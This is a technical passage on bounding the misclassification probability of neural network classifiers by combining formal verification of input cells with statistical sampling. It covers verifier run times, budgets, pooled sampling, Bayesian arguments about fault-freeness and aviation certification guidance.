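Counting forward passes gives a better forecast of running time. A 95% upper bound of 0.0001 takes about 30,000 error-free draws per cell, so 10,000 cells take 300 million passes. The timings reported by Webb and colleagues work out to about 4 million passes per second for a network with two hidden layers, and about 1,400 for DenseNet, which has 2 million weights. At those rates, the 300 million passes would take just over a minute on the small network and 60 hours on DenseNet. If each cell had a misclassification probability of one in a million, splitting at their main settings would take about 33 hours for the same 10,000 cells on the small network and 11 years on DenseNet.

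If the assessor wants 95% confidence that all 10,000 bounds hold at once, the simplest correction is to divide the 5% failure rate equally among the cells. Each cell then needs about 122,000 draws instead of 30,000.

The number of cells depends on their width and on how much of the operational profile they have to cover. The dense artificial points lie closer together, so Zhao and colleagues halved the side of the cells, which gave four times as many; with d inputs, it gives 2^d times as many. For images, they suggest ranking the cells by weight, assessing the heaviest until they cover, say, 99% of the profile, and conservatively setting λ_i to 1 for the rest. The remaining 1% then adds 0.01 to the bound on λ, so claiming one error in 10,000 would require assessing cells that cover more than 99.99% of the profile.

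### Why some cells take so long to verify

If each of the 170,000 MNIST cells used up a 100-second time limit, verification would take 197 days on one machine, compared with 20 hours for the published sampling run. In practice, verification time varies greatly from cell to cell, even within one network.

One cause is the number of unstable neurons, which limits how deep the search can go. Smaller cells have fewer unstable neurons. If the example network covered the whole unit square, divided into a 250 by 250 grid of cells, its two ReLUs would be unstable only in the 250 cells on the diagonal. One pass of CROWN would be enough for each of the other 62,250.

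The cell's distance from a decision boundary also affects how much computation it needs, because a loose bound can still prove the cell when the true margin is large. Interval bounds in the example cell are 0.2 too low. With c = 0.5 they still prove the cell at once, but with c = 0.3 the verifier has to split. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) saw this effect in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* when they searched for the widest box around each image that a verifier could prove robust. Timeouts and memory failures clustered near the width where the verifier stopped finding proofs and started finding counterexamples.

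Cells that contain errors are usually easier to assess. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that attacks often find the errors quickly, and that the difficult cases are boxes that contain no errors but are hard to verify. They construct such boxes, and one of their designs uses pairs of neurons in which at least one is always active. A verifier that treats each neuron separately misses this dependence. Interval bounds have the same problem with the example cell.

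Leaving out the cells that are hardest to verify isn't necessarily safe. In the Siemens problem, the border between the classes runs through the densest part of the operational profile, so these cells are also likely to be among those with the highest operational probability.

### Measured times

In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) ran eight complete verifiers with default settings on 79 image classifiers, using 100 images per network. Each query, meaning one network and one box, had a one-hour limit. The study took about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time. For boxes extending 0.012 around the image, the best GPU verifier settled 90% of 2,500 queries on MNIST networks with ReLUs and 93% of 2,500 on CIFAR-10. The best CPU verifiers settled 72% on MNIST and 37% on CIFAR-10, but many of the CIFAR-10 failures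 occurred because the verifiers couldn't read the network's format.

In the study by König and colleagues, β-CROWN, the best verifier on MNIST, averaged 96 seconds over the queries that at least one GPU verifier settled. They counted each of its 61 failures on these queries as a full hour, which accounts for about 95 of the 96 seconds. The queries that β-CROWN did settle took roughly one second each on average. Nearly all its failures on MNIST were program errors rather than timeouts.

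In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) ran α,β-CROWN on 7,519 queries, with a limit of 600 seconds per query, on an H100, a fast data-centre GPU. The queries took 326 GPU hours in total, and 5,785 of them were settled. If the other 1,734 all ran to the limit, they took 289 of those hours (89%), and the settled queries took 23 seconds each on average.

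The share of queries that a verifier settles depends heavily on which queries the researchers chose.

| Study | Queries | Limit per query | Hardware | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| König and colleagues | 2,500, MNIST, β-CROWN | 3,600 s | Older consumer GPU | 90% |
| Bosman and colleagues | 107,495, MNIST, boxes of many widths | 3,600 s | One CPU core | 91% |
| Kaulen and colleagues | 4,519, MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images | 600 s | H100 GPU | 92% |
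| Kaulen and colleagues | 3,000, mostly hard competition problems | 600 s | H100 GPU | 54% |
| Fukuda and colleagues | 552, neither very easy nor very hard, α,β-CROWN | 1,000 s | 8-core CPU | 45% |

A shorter time limit does not necessarily leave many more cells undecided. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses α,β-CROWN to check parts of networks, allowed 45 seconds of branch and bound per query. In its main experiments, 1% of cases timed out on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 1.6% on traffic signs, and 5% on an aircraft-taxiing network that ran without a GPU.

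Even if only a few per cent of cells are unresolved, they take a lot of computing time when there are thousands to assess. In Kaulen's 1,000-second runs with the winner of the 2026 competition, the unresolved images alone would take one machine 36 hours for the easiest network and more than 16 days for the hardest.

None of these figures carries over directly to a reliability model. König and colleagues used boxes that extend 0.012 from the image, while Dong and colleagues' MNIST cells extend 0.3, 25 times as far. Most studies also leave out images that the network misclassifies from the start. König and colleagues also compared prices, estimating that renting a GPU cost 46.9 times as much as the processor time for one query. When they cut the GPU time limit by that factor, to 77 seconds, GPU verifiers were still the most cost-efficient in many categories.

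### Sharing work between cells

A GPU is efficient when it does the same calculation on many inputs at once. Sampling works this way, and so does the first pass of CROWN, because all the cells go through the same network. During branch and bound, GPU verifiers put many cases of one cell into each batch. *Fast and Complete* (2020) reports that, on one of its larger networks, this approach took a twentieth of the time of an earlier verifier based on linear programming. The speedup came partly from batching and partly from optimising the bounds, which the paper found to be crucial.

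When a network has few inputs, one proof can cover a whole block of neighbouring cells that share a label. For example, a grid of 256 by 256 cells might have a straight vertical border between the classes. If the verifier can prove every square the border doesn't cross, it can start with the whole grid and cut each unproved square into quarters until it reaches single cells. This takes about 1,000 queries instead of 65,536. Real savings would be smaller, because more neurons are unstable over large squares. The method hardly helps for images, because the boxes around sampled images rarely adjoin.

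When boxes are nested, a proof for the wider box also covers the narrower one, and a counterexample in the narrower box also applies to the wider one. Bosman and colleagues use this to cancel queries whose answer has become known. Their search for the widest provable box still took about 12 queries and 3.5 hours of processor time per MNIST image on average. At that rate, 10,000 cells would take about four years on one core. For images, this search would be wasted effort in a reliability sum, because proving a box even slightly narrower than its cell hardly lowers the bound on λ_i.

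Cells that lie far apart can share the second half of a proof. In the example network with c = 0.3, the margin is at least 0.02 whenever both ReLU outputs are between 0 and 0.14. After proving this once, the verifier can reuse the result for every cell of side 0.1 along the diagonal, because interval bounds show that both outputs are at most 0.1 in each cell. In a deep network, a shared proof avoids repeating the work on all the later layers, provided that the cells produce similar values in the middle of the network.

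Retraining a network invalidates its proofs, but the verifier may save work by starting from the final cases of the old search instead of finding them again. In a search tree where each split creates two cases, slightly more than half the nodes are final cases, so this saves at most about half the bound calculations. The saving disappears if retraining changes which neurons are unstable.

The best-measured saving comes from stopping searches early when they are unlikely to finish in time. Every ten seconds, the method of Kaulen and colleagues checks the current bounds, the number of unstable neurons, the depth of the tree and the share of branches already proved. It stops the search if a classifier trained on earlier runs predicts from these, with at least 99% confidence, that the search won't finish in time. This cut running time by an average of 64% across three verifiers and their test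 sets. For α,β-CROWN, the total fell from 326 to 71 GPU hours, but it lost 17 of its 5,785 verdicts.

A wrong prediction doesn't affect soundness, because the cell just counts as unresolved. But the classifier needs training data from the same network and verifier, and the saving doesn't account for the time spent collecting it. An assessor with 10,000 cells could run the verifier to the full limit on the first few hundred, train the classifier on the results, and use it for the rest.

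### A staged procedure and a budget for 10,000 cells

Most verifiers run an attack first, then compute quick bounds, then use branch and bound. An assessor can apply the same order to the whole list of cells, finishing each stage before starting the next, so that the slowest method runs only on the cells that the earlier stages leave undecided.

1. Attack every cell and draw a small random sample from it. A cell with a known error cannot be verified, so it skips the next two stages.
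2. Run an incomplete verifier, such as CROWN followed by α-CROWN, on the others.
3. Sort the unresolved cells by weight and run a complete verifier on the heaviest.
4. Draw a larger, fresh sample from every cell without a proof, to obtain an upper bound on λ_i.

The following budget is for one GPU and a mid-sized image network. All the rates and outcomes are assumptions, although the 25 seconds for a settled query is close to the average in Kaulen and colleagues' data.

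| Stage | Cells | Assumed rate | Assumed outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack and 1,000 draws | 10,000 | 0.1 s per cell | Errors in 2,000 | 17 minutes |
| Incomplete verifier | 8,000 | 1 s per cell | 5,000 verified | 2.2 hours |
| Complete verifier, 600 s limit | Heaviest 500 of the remaining 3,000 | 25 s if settled, 600 s if not | 200 verified, 50 violated, 250 unresolved | 43 hours |
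| 30,000 draws | 4,800 without a proof | 100,000 passes per second | Bound of 0.0001 where no error appears | 24 minutes |

The total is about 46 hours, of which the complete verifier takes 43 to settle 250 cells. Running it on all 3,000 unresolved cells would take 11 days. If early stopping saved the average 64%, the third stage would take about 16 hours. On a network as slow as DenseNet, sampling in the last stage would take 29 hours instead of 24 minutes.

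Two verifiers may do better than one in the third stage. König and colleagues found that Neurify alone, with up to an hour of processor time per query, settled 915 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 queries. Splitting that hour equally between Neurify and VeriNet settled 963. On MNIST, the best pair settled only 18 more queries than the best single verifier.

The assessor could instead use the 43 hours for more sampling. At 100,000 passes per second, that allows about 31 million draws for each of the 500 heaviest cells. If no error appears in a cell, that is enough for an upper bound of one in ten million. Under the assumed rates, the verifier leaves half of these cells unresolved, so sampling gives a useful bound for more of them. However, the 200 proofs hold for any within-cell distribution, so the complete verifier is most useful on heavy cells where that distribution is in serious doubt.

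### How training changes the balance

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, removes many errors but can make verification slower. Bosman and colleagues found that one small MNIST network had 59 and 69 times as many timeouts after two common forms of adversarial training as after ordinary training. Attacks find errors in fewer cells, which leaves more for the verifier, and the cells that no longer contain errors may have margins too small for the verifier's bounds to prove them error-free.

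Other training methods include the bounds in the training objective. DiffAI computes an outer approximation of what the network can output over a box and penalises the network when that approximation includes errors. Training therefore favours networks on which simple bounds are tight. On a small convolutional MNIST network, DiffAI reduced the verification time. It also halved the average gap between the widest box proved free of errors and the narrowest box known to contain one, from 0.012 to 0.006. Adversarial training widened the gap to 0.037.

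In the budget above, suppose adversarial training reduces the number of cells with known errors from 2,000 to 500, and the incomplete verifier still proves 5,000. Running the complete verifier on the remaining 4,500 cells would take 16 days rather than 11. If training for tight bounds instead left only 1,000 cells, this stage would take under four days.

Robust training doesn't change the number of error-free draws needed for a given bound. Splitting becomes slower because each tenfold drop in λ_i adds a level, which takes about 10 million passes at Webb and colleagues' settings. Robust training can also reduce ordinary accuracy. After adversarial training, the test accuracy of one of Bosman and colleagues' traffic-sign networks fell from 80% to about 61%. Such a network may be robust around the images it classifies correctly and still have a much higher overall misclassification probability.

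## Combining verdicts and estimates in a reliability claim

An assessment of 10,000 cells ends with a mixture of results. Many cells have a proof, others have a sample, and a few have neither, perhaps because time ran out or because the data show two labels in one cell. The assessor can still bound the overall misclassification probability by replacing each unknown λ_i with the highest value that the evidence allows:

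λ ≤ Σ Op_i u_i.

Here u_i is 0 for a verified cell, the upper confidence bound for a sampled cell, and 1 for a cell without usable evidence. If a verifier has proved an upper bound on the misclassification probability, u_i is that bound. The example cell with c = 0.1998 and weight 0.01 adds 0.01 to the total if the only evidence is a verdict of "violated". It adds 0.000001 after 30,000 error-free draws, and 0.00000003 after a verifier has divided it into a grid with 2,048 squares per side.

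The following case has 10,000 cells, half of them verified.

| Cells | Number | Total weight | u_i | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 5,000 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampled, no errors in 30,000 draws each | 4,900 | 0.099 | 0.0001 | 0.0000099 |
| Unresolved and not sampled | 100 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| All | 10,000 | 1 | | 0.00101 |

The 100 unresolved cells account for 99% of the bound but only a thousandth of the profile. Doubling the samples in the other 4,900 cells would take 147 million more draws and lower the total by 0.5%. Sampling the 100 cells would take 3 million draws and, if no error appeared, lower the total a hundredfold, to 0.00001. This requires a known label for each cell; otherwise, someone must first label inputs from the cells.

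### Confidence in one cell and in all of them

With 4,900 sampled cells, as many as 245 of the 95% bounds could be too low in a typical run, and the assessor would not know which. Dividing the 5% equally among the cells corrects for this. With 10,000 cells, the correction raises the sample per cell from about 30,000 draws to 122,000, which is only a fourfold increase because the required sample grows with the logarithm of the number of cells.

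The weighted total does not always need this correction. Suppose all 4,900 samples are free of errors and the assessor concludes that the weighted average of λ_i over these cells is at most 0.0001. If this is false, at least one cell has a λ_i above 0.0001, and that cell had less than a 5% chance of producing an error-free sample. The conclusion therefore has 95% confidence without the correction. A claim that λ_i is below 0.0001 in every cell does need the correction.

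Dong and colleagues combine cells by adding variances, which requires all the λ_i and weights to be independent. They concede that this is hard to justify. The weights cannot be independent because they sum to 1, and a wrong assumption about the within-cell distribution could make the estimates too low in thousands of cells at once. Dividing the failure rate among the cells is valid however the sampling errors are related, but it does not protect against a wrong assumption that all the samples share.

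### One sample for all the cells without a proof

If only the total matters, the assessor can treat all the unverified cells as one region and sample it as a whole, which takes fewer samples than sampling each cell separately.

1. Set the verified cells aside and add up the weights of the others. Call the total W.
2. Pick one of the unverified cells at random, with probability Op_i/W.
3. Draw one input from that cell and compare the network's output with the cell's label.
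4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are n draws, with n fixed in advance.

The verified cells contribute nothing to λ, so a draw is an error with probability λ/W. By the bound for an error-free sample, no errors in n draws means that λ/W is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, and so

λ ≤ 3W/n.

In the case above, W is 0.1 if the 100 unresolved cells have labels and can join the pool. A sample of 30,000 draws with no errors then gives λ ≤ 0.00001. Sampling each cell separately would take 150 million draws for the same bound. If the pooled sample contains k errors, the assessor multiplies the exact binomial bound for k errors by W. One error in 30,000 draws gives a bound of 0.000016. If some cells have no usable label, they stay out of the pool and add their full weight to the bound, which would still be about 0.001.

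The table shows how much sampling the proofs replace.

| Share of the profile verified | Bound on λ from 30,000 clean draws | Clean draws needed for λ ≤ 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 300,000 |
| 50% | 0.00005 | 150,000 |
| 90% | 0.00001 | 30,000 |
| 99% | 0.000001 | 3,000 |

Verifying 90% of the profile therefore helps as much as a tenfold larger sample, while verifying half of it helps only as much as doubling the sample. The benefit depends on the total weight of the verified cells rather than on how many there are.

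Suppose the example cell has weight 0.01 and the other unverified cells, with a total weight of 0.09, contain no errors. With c = 0.3, the verifier removes the example cell from the pool, W is 0.09, and 30,000 draws give a bound of 0.000009. With c = 0.1998, the cell stays in the pool and receives about 3,000 of the draws, which almost certainly include no errors. The bound is then 0.00001, far above the true λ of 0.00000001 but low enough for most purposes. With c = 0.15, the draws include about 188 errors and the bound is about 0.0007, close to the true λ of 0.000625.

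The proofs save little time when draws are fast. At 100,000 forward passes per second, the 270,000 draws they save would have taken less than three seconds. The saving matters more when each test needs a person or a vehicle. Suppose 300,000 inputs are recorded in use and 90% fall in verified cells. The network classified those correctly, so people need to label only the other 30,000. If the network got all of these right too, it made no errors in 300,000 real inputs, and λ is at most 0.00001. This version requires only that the recorded inputs represent future use and that the proofs and their labels are right. It doesn't need estimated weights or an assumption about how inputs are spread within a cell.

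For images, the same idea improves on estimating λ_i in a limited number of boxes, where most of the uncertainty comes from which boxes are chosen. Picking a new box for every draw, with probability proportional to its weight, gives an exact binomial bound on the weighted average of λ_i over the boxes for the same number of passes.

### Conditions, and when single cells matter

The bound λ ≤ 3W/n depends on the labels, the weights and the within-cell distribution, and it is most sensitive to errors in the labels. If 10,000 cells had equal weights, each would account for 0.0001 of the profile. A single verified cell with the wrong label could then contribute 0.0001 to λ, ten times the bound of 0.00001, and more draws would not reveal the mistake.

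Errors in the weights are easier to allow for. If no unverified cell's actual weight in use is more than r times the assessor's estimate, the bound is too low by at most a factor of r. The division of weight among the verified cells doesn't matter, since each contributes zero. For the same reason, the distribution within a cell matters only for cells in the pool.

A pooled sample of 30,000 gives 5,000 cells an average of six draws each, which is useless for judging any one of them. An assessor still needs figures for single cells in several situations:

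- The operational profile may change. With separate bounds, the assessor can recompute the sum with new weights and no new draws.
- Engineers want to know which cells to retrain on.
- Errors differ in severity. Dong and colleagues point out that if the points in the unit square stood for traffic lights, calling a red light green would be dangerous and the reverse would only be a nuisance.
- Failures of the network may coincide with failures elsewhere in the system, as when fog affects two sensors at once.

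In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) recommend one overall figure if failures of the perception component are unrelated to those of other components. If the failures are related, they recommend a guarantee for the particular input, which corresponds to λ_i.

### Proof as a belief that there are no faults

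So far we have treated a proof as certain. Researchers who work on conventional safety software have long had to combine proofs with test results without assuming this, and they treat a proof as evidence for a belief.

Safety standards demand careful development, inspection and sometimes formal proof, but Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that there is no scientific basis for converting such evidence into a failure rate. The evidence can, however, support a probability that the software has no relevant faults. If that probability is 90%, the software has at least a 90% chance of handling any number of demands without failing, however it is used. For a system that faces 10,000 demands in its lifetime, an assessor would have to demonstrate a failure probability of 0.00001 per demand to reach the same assurance by testing.

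They do not think this belief is enough by itself. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a piece of avionics software has no faults, but if it does have faults, it fails on 1% of flights. Few people would accept that risk, so the assessor also needs tests to limit the damage if the belief is wrong.

Combining a verification verdict with a sampling estimate requires a prior distribution, and the hard part is specifying how often the software fails if it has faults. Strigini and Povyakalo avoid this choice by proving that the worst case puts all the probability of faulty software on a single failure rate, q, and then searching for the q that gives the most pessimistic prediction. This q is an intermediate value, because a few failure-free tests would rule out a high q, and a very low q would hardly ever produce failures. For predicting the next input after n failure-free tests, it is close to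 1/n.

The table applies their method to 30,000 error-free inputs drawn from the whole operational profile.

| Prior belief that λ is exactly zero | Worst-case expected λ after the sample |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0000093 |
| 90% | 0.0000013 |
| 99% | 0.00000012 |

When the prior belief is strong, the result is roughly the prior doubt divided by 2.7n. The effects of proof and testing therefore multiply, and reducing the doubt tenfold lowers the result about as much as using a sample ten times larger.

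In the 50% row, the worst-case search gives a value more than 8,000 times higher than the mean that the same sample gives with even odds of perfection and a uniform distribution over the other values. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that pessimism before the tests can produce optimism after them, and the uniform distribution looks pessimistic beforehand because it gives a faulty network an average failure probability of one half.

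One failure reduces the belief in perfection to zero. They regard this as a strength, since engineers do withdraw a supposedly fault-free product when they find a design fault in it. In the cell model, an error in an unverified cell raises the bound a little, but an error in a verified cell proves that the verifier, the label or the deployed network is wrong, and casts doubt on every other proof made the same way.

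In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed an experiment to validate this theory. At the time, there was still no direct support for deriving a numerical belief in perfection from the fact that a standard had been followed.

### A second channel that may be perfect

The best-known use of a probability of perfection is in systems with a backup. At the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, a software system of about 100,000 lines of code can shut down the reactor, and so can a much simpler hard-wired one. If both systems are fallible, an assessor can't multiply their failure probabilities to get the probability that both fail, because a situation that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other.

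In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) showed that the main system's failure probability can validly be multiplied by the probability that the backup is imperfect. Whether the backup is imperfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so if both probabilities are known, the main system's failure on a particular demand gives no information about it. They illustrate this with a failure probability of 0.001 for the main system and a probability of imperfection of 0.01 for the backup, which multiply to 0.00001. Adding another 0.00001 for causes common to both, such as a misunderstood safety requirement, gives a failure probability of about 0.00002 for the whole system.

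Common causes of failure limit the reliability that can be claimed. According to Littlewood and Rushby, British assessors commonly refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below about 0.0001 or 0.00001, because some doubt about the top-level requirements always remains. For a classifier, wrong labels are a common cause because they would distort the assessments of both the network and any backup checked against the same labels.

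Zhao and colleagues, in their 2020 framework, mention a design in which a small, formally verified classifier takes over whenever the main network's confidence is low. The multiplication rule does not cover this design, because the backup does not take over when the main network makes an error with high confidence. The rule could apply only if the backup were able to intervene on every input.

### Allowing for a verifier that may be wrong

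Perfection is an unlikely property for a whole neural network. Bensalem and colleagues, whose co-authors include Huang and Zhao of the cell model, consider it implausible for real applications because failures are too easy to find. The 2020 framework of Zhao and colleagues therefore also accepts weaker beliefs, and one of its examples takes a belief from robustness verification. A verifier proves regions around known inputs, and ε is the share of the input space outside them. With uniformly distributed inputs, λ is at most ε if the proofs are valid and each region has one correct label. The assessor has confidence θ in these conditions, which gives

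Pr(λ ≤ ε) = θ.

The remaining 1 − θ covers faults in the verifier and wrong labels. The assessor then uses operational data to update the belief by *conservative Bayesian inference*, which searches for the worst prior distribution consistent with their beliefs, as in Strigini and Povyakalo's calculation. Zhao and colleagues leave open how to determine θ, but suggest expert judgement and statistics on the reliability of verification tools.

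Using a partial proof this way loses most of its value. In the 10,000-cell case, ε is 0.1. The belief "λ is at most 0.1 with confidence 99%" is consistent with a prior that puts all 99% on exactly 0.1, and no number of clean tests can shift that probability to a lower value. The worst-case expected λ stays at 0.1 or above even after 30,000 clean tests, while the pooled sample gives a bound of 0.00001.

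*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) defends a similar result: the worst-case probability of handling future demands correctly is zero even though the software has handled most past demands correctly. It argues that the method can be only as conservative as the assessor's beliefs and observations allow. That is fair, but it also means that the assessor should state everything the proof supports. A proof for 90% of the profile supports the belief that λ_i is zero in specific known cells, which is a much stronger claim than a limit on the total.

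A belief in perfection becomes reasonable again when it applies only to the verified cells. If the assessor is 99% sure that the verifier's proofs are valid, then without any tests, the 1% chance that they are invalid could contribute up to 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 to the expected λ, which is 900 times the bound from the pooled sample. If the assessor also draws 30,000 inputs from the verified cells, in proportion to their weights, and finds no error, the worst-case contribution drops to about 0.0000001. Verified cells are therefore worth sampling too, even though the sample is redundant if the proofs are valid.

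These draws address faults in the verifier and, if they run on the deployed device, differences between that device and the verified network. They cannot reduce doubt about the labels. For this the assessor can follow a rule that Littlewood and Rushby quote from Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The second half applies here. With 5% doubt from the pooled sample and 1% doubt about the proofs and labels, the assessor can claim λ ≤ 0.00001 with 94% confidence. (Strictly, the 5% is a failure rate over repeated samples and the 1% is a degree of belief, so the sum is informal.)

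If engineers retrain a network after finding an error, they can restart the count of failures and successes from zero or keep the earlier results, as if the repair had changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments* cites work by Littlewood and Wright showing that keeping the earlier results is more cautious for conventional software. Even this may be too optimistic for a neural network, because retraining can introduce errors in cells that previously had none.

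### Whether to insist on proof

Strigini and Povyakalo mention a long-standing school of thought in computer science that rejects software reliability assessment altogether because software can and should be correct. Few people would say this of an image classifier, but two arguments for proof still apply. A verified cell contributes zero to the misclassification probability under every operational profile, which is useful for a component sold for many different vehicles. It also contributes zero when an attacker chooses the input, whereas a λ_i of one in a million offers no protection against an attacker who knows where the errors are.

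Webb and colleagues consider it almost certainly infeasible to train a network that never misclassifies an object in a vehicle's path, yet the manufacturer still has to decide whether to deploy an imperfect one. Their probability describes failures under a chosen distribution of inputs. They note that this distribution can give more weight to failures that do more damage, but a fixed distribution can't represent an opponent who searches for errors and adapts. The disagreement is therefore partly about which threats the network will face. The probability is the relevant quantity for a sensor exposed only to noise and weather, but it is not enough for a camera that reads signs in a public street, where anyone can put a sticker on a sign.

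Bensalem and colleagues describe the same division as a "binary" and a "probabilistic" view of safety. On the binary view, engineers establish the boundary within which a system is safe and then operate it there with confidence. They think this view suits simpler systems and prefer the probabilistic one for systems that learn. They consider it infeasible in practice to guarantee that no failure can occur, because the environment is too uncertain. They think it is achievable to state that the error probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, but expect this to require a *runtime monitor*, a program that checks each input during use and rejects those on which the network may be wrong.

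Their proposed monitor groups recorded data by similarity, encloses each group in a box, and accepts an input if it falls in a box where the network has performed well. One guarantee limits the error rate inside each box, and another limits the chance that a future input falls outside the known boxes. They leave combining these guarantees to future work. The mixed bound combines them, using cells instead of boxes.

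In the worked case, a monitor could also lower the error bound by refusing some inputs and passing them to a human or a safe fallback. If it refused every input from the 100 unresolved cells, the bound on errors that the system acts upon would fall from 0.00101 to 0.00001, with one input in a thousand refused. If it accepted only inputs from verified cells, the bound would be zero as long as the proofs and labels are right, but it would refuse one input in ten. The binary view then applies within the verified cells, and the probability of an input falling outside them measures how often the system is unavailable. For high-dimensional images, where verified boxes are usually much smaller than the cells, such a monitor would refuse nearly every input.

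### What standards and aviation guidance accept

The acceptable value of λ has to come from the system around the classifier. Dong and colleagues propose starting with a tolerable accident rate and using a diagram of how component failures combine to derive a limit for each component. The principles for setting the tolerable rate differ by industry. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, the US Food and Drug Administration requires substantial equivalence to a device already on the market, and British practice requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. When Dong and colleagues wrote, there was no commonly accepted procedure for applying these principles to systems that learn.

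The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) sets out how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. A proof made in this way supports assigning a misclassification probability of zero to a verified cell. The assessor needs other evidence for the weights, the labels and the addition over cells.

European aviation has gone further towards accepting such proofs. *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the aircraft systems maker Collins Aerospace, covers the use of formal methods to assess robustness. In slides presenting the project, Cofer (2023) describes formal methods as "anticipated means of compliance" for a set of key certification objectives, meaning ways an applicant could show that a requirement is met. The demonstration used a model that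 estimates the remaining life of a piece of equipment, so its output was a number rather than a class. EASA and Collins Aerospace state that the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs. This amounts to accepting one kind of evidence in principle, without approving a particular network.

A second project, MLEAP, addresses statistical evidence. Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried it out for EASA, which lists its three subjects as the representativeness of data, guarantees of generalisation, and robustness. These correspond closely to the parts of the mixed bound. Representative data support the weights, generalisation concerns the error rate on new inputs, and a verifier can prove robustness. The project's test cases were ACAS Xu, speech recognition for air traffic control, and visual inspection for maintenance.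 The last two have far larger inputs than ACAS Xu.

The European agency planned to issue general guidance before approving its first applications. The US Federal Aviation Administration chose to learn from individual applications first, and its 2024 roadmap focuses on the evidence needed for specific uses. An American applicant may therefore have to negotiate case by case what mix of proofs and samples is acceptable.

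Aviation requires the probability of the most serious failures to be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. In the worked case, 300 million draws from the pool with no misclassifications would give a bound of one in a billion per input, and would take 50 minutes at 100,000 passes per second. The draws are easy to check because each one takes its label from the cell. But the claim is true only if cells with wrong labels account for no more than about a billionth of the profile, and no sample of labelled data is large enough to show that. Littlewood and Rushby put the practical limit of credible random testing at a probability of about 0.0001, for tests with a sound way of telling right answers from wrong ones.
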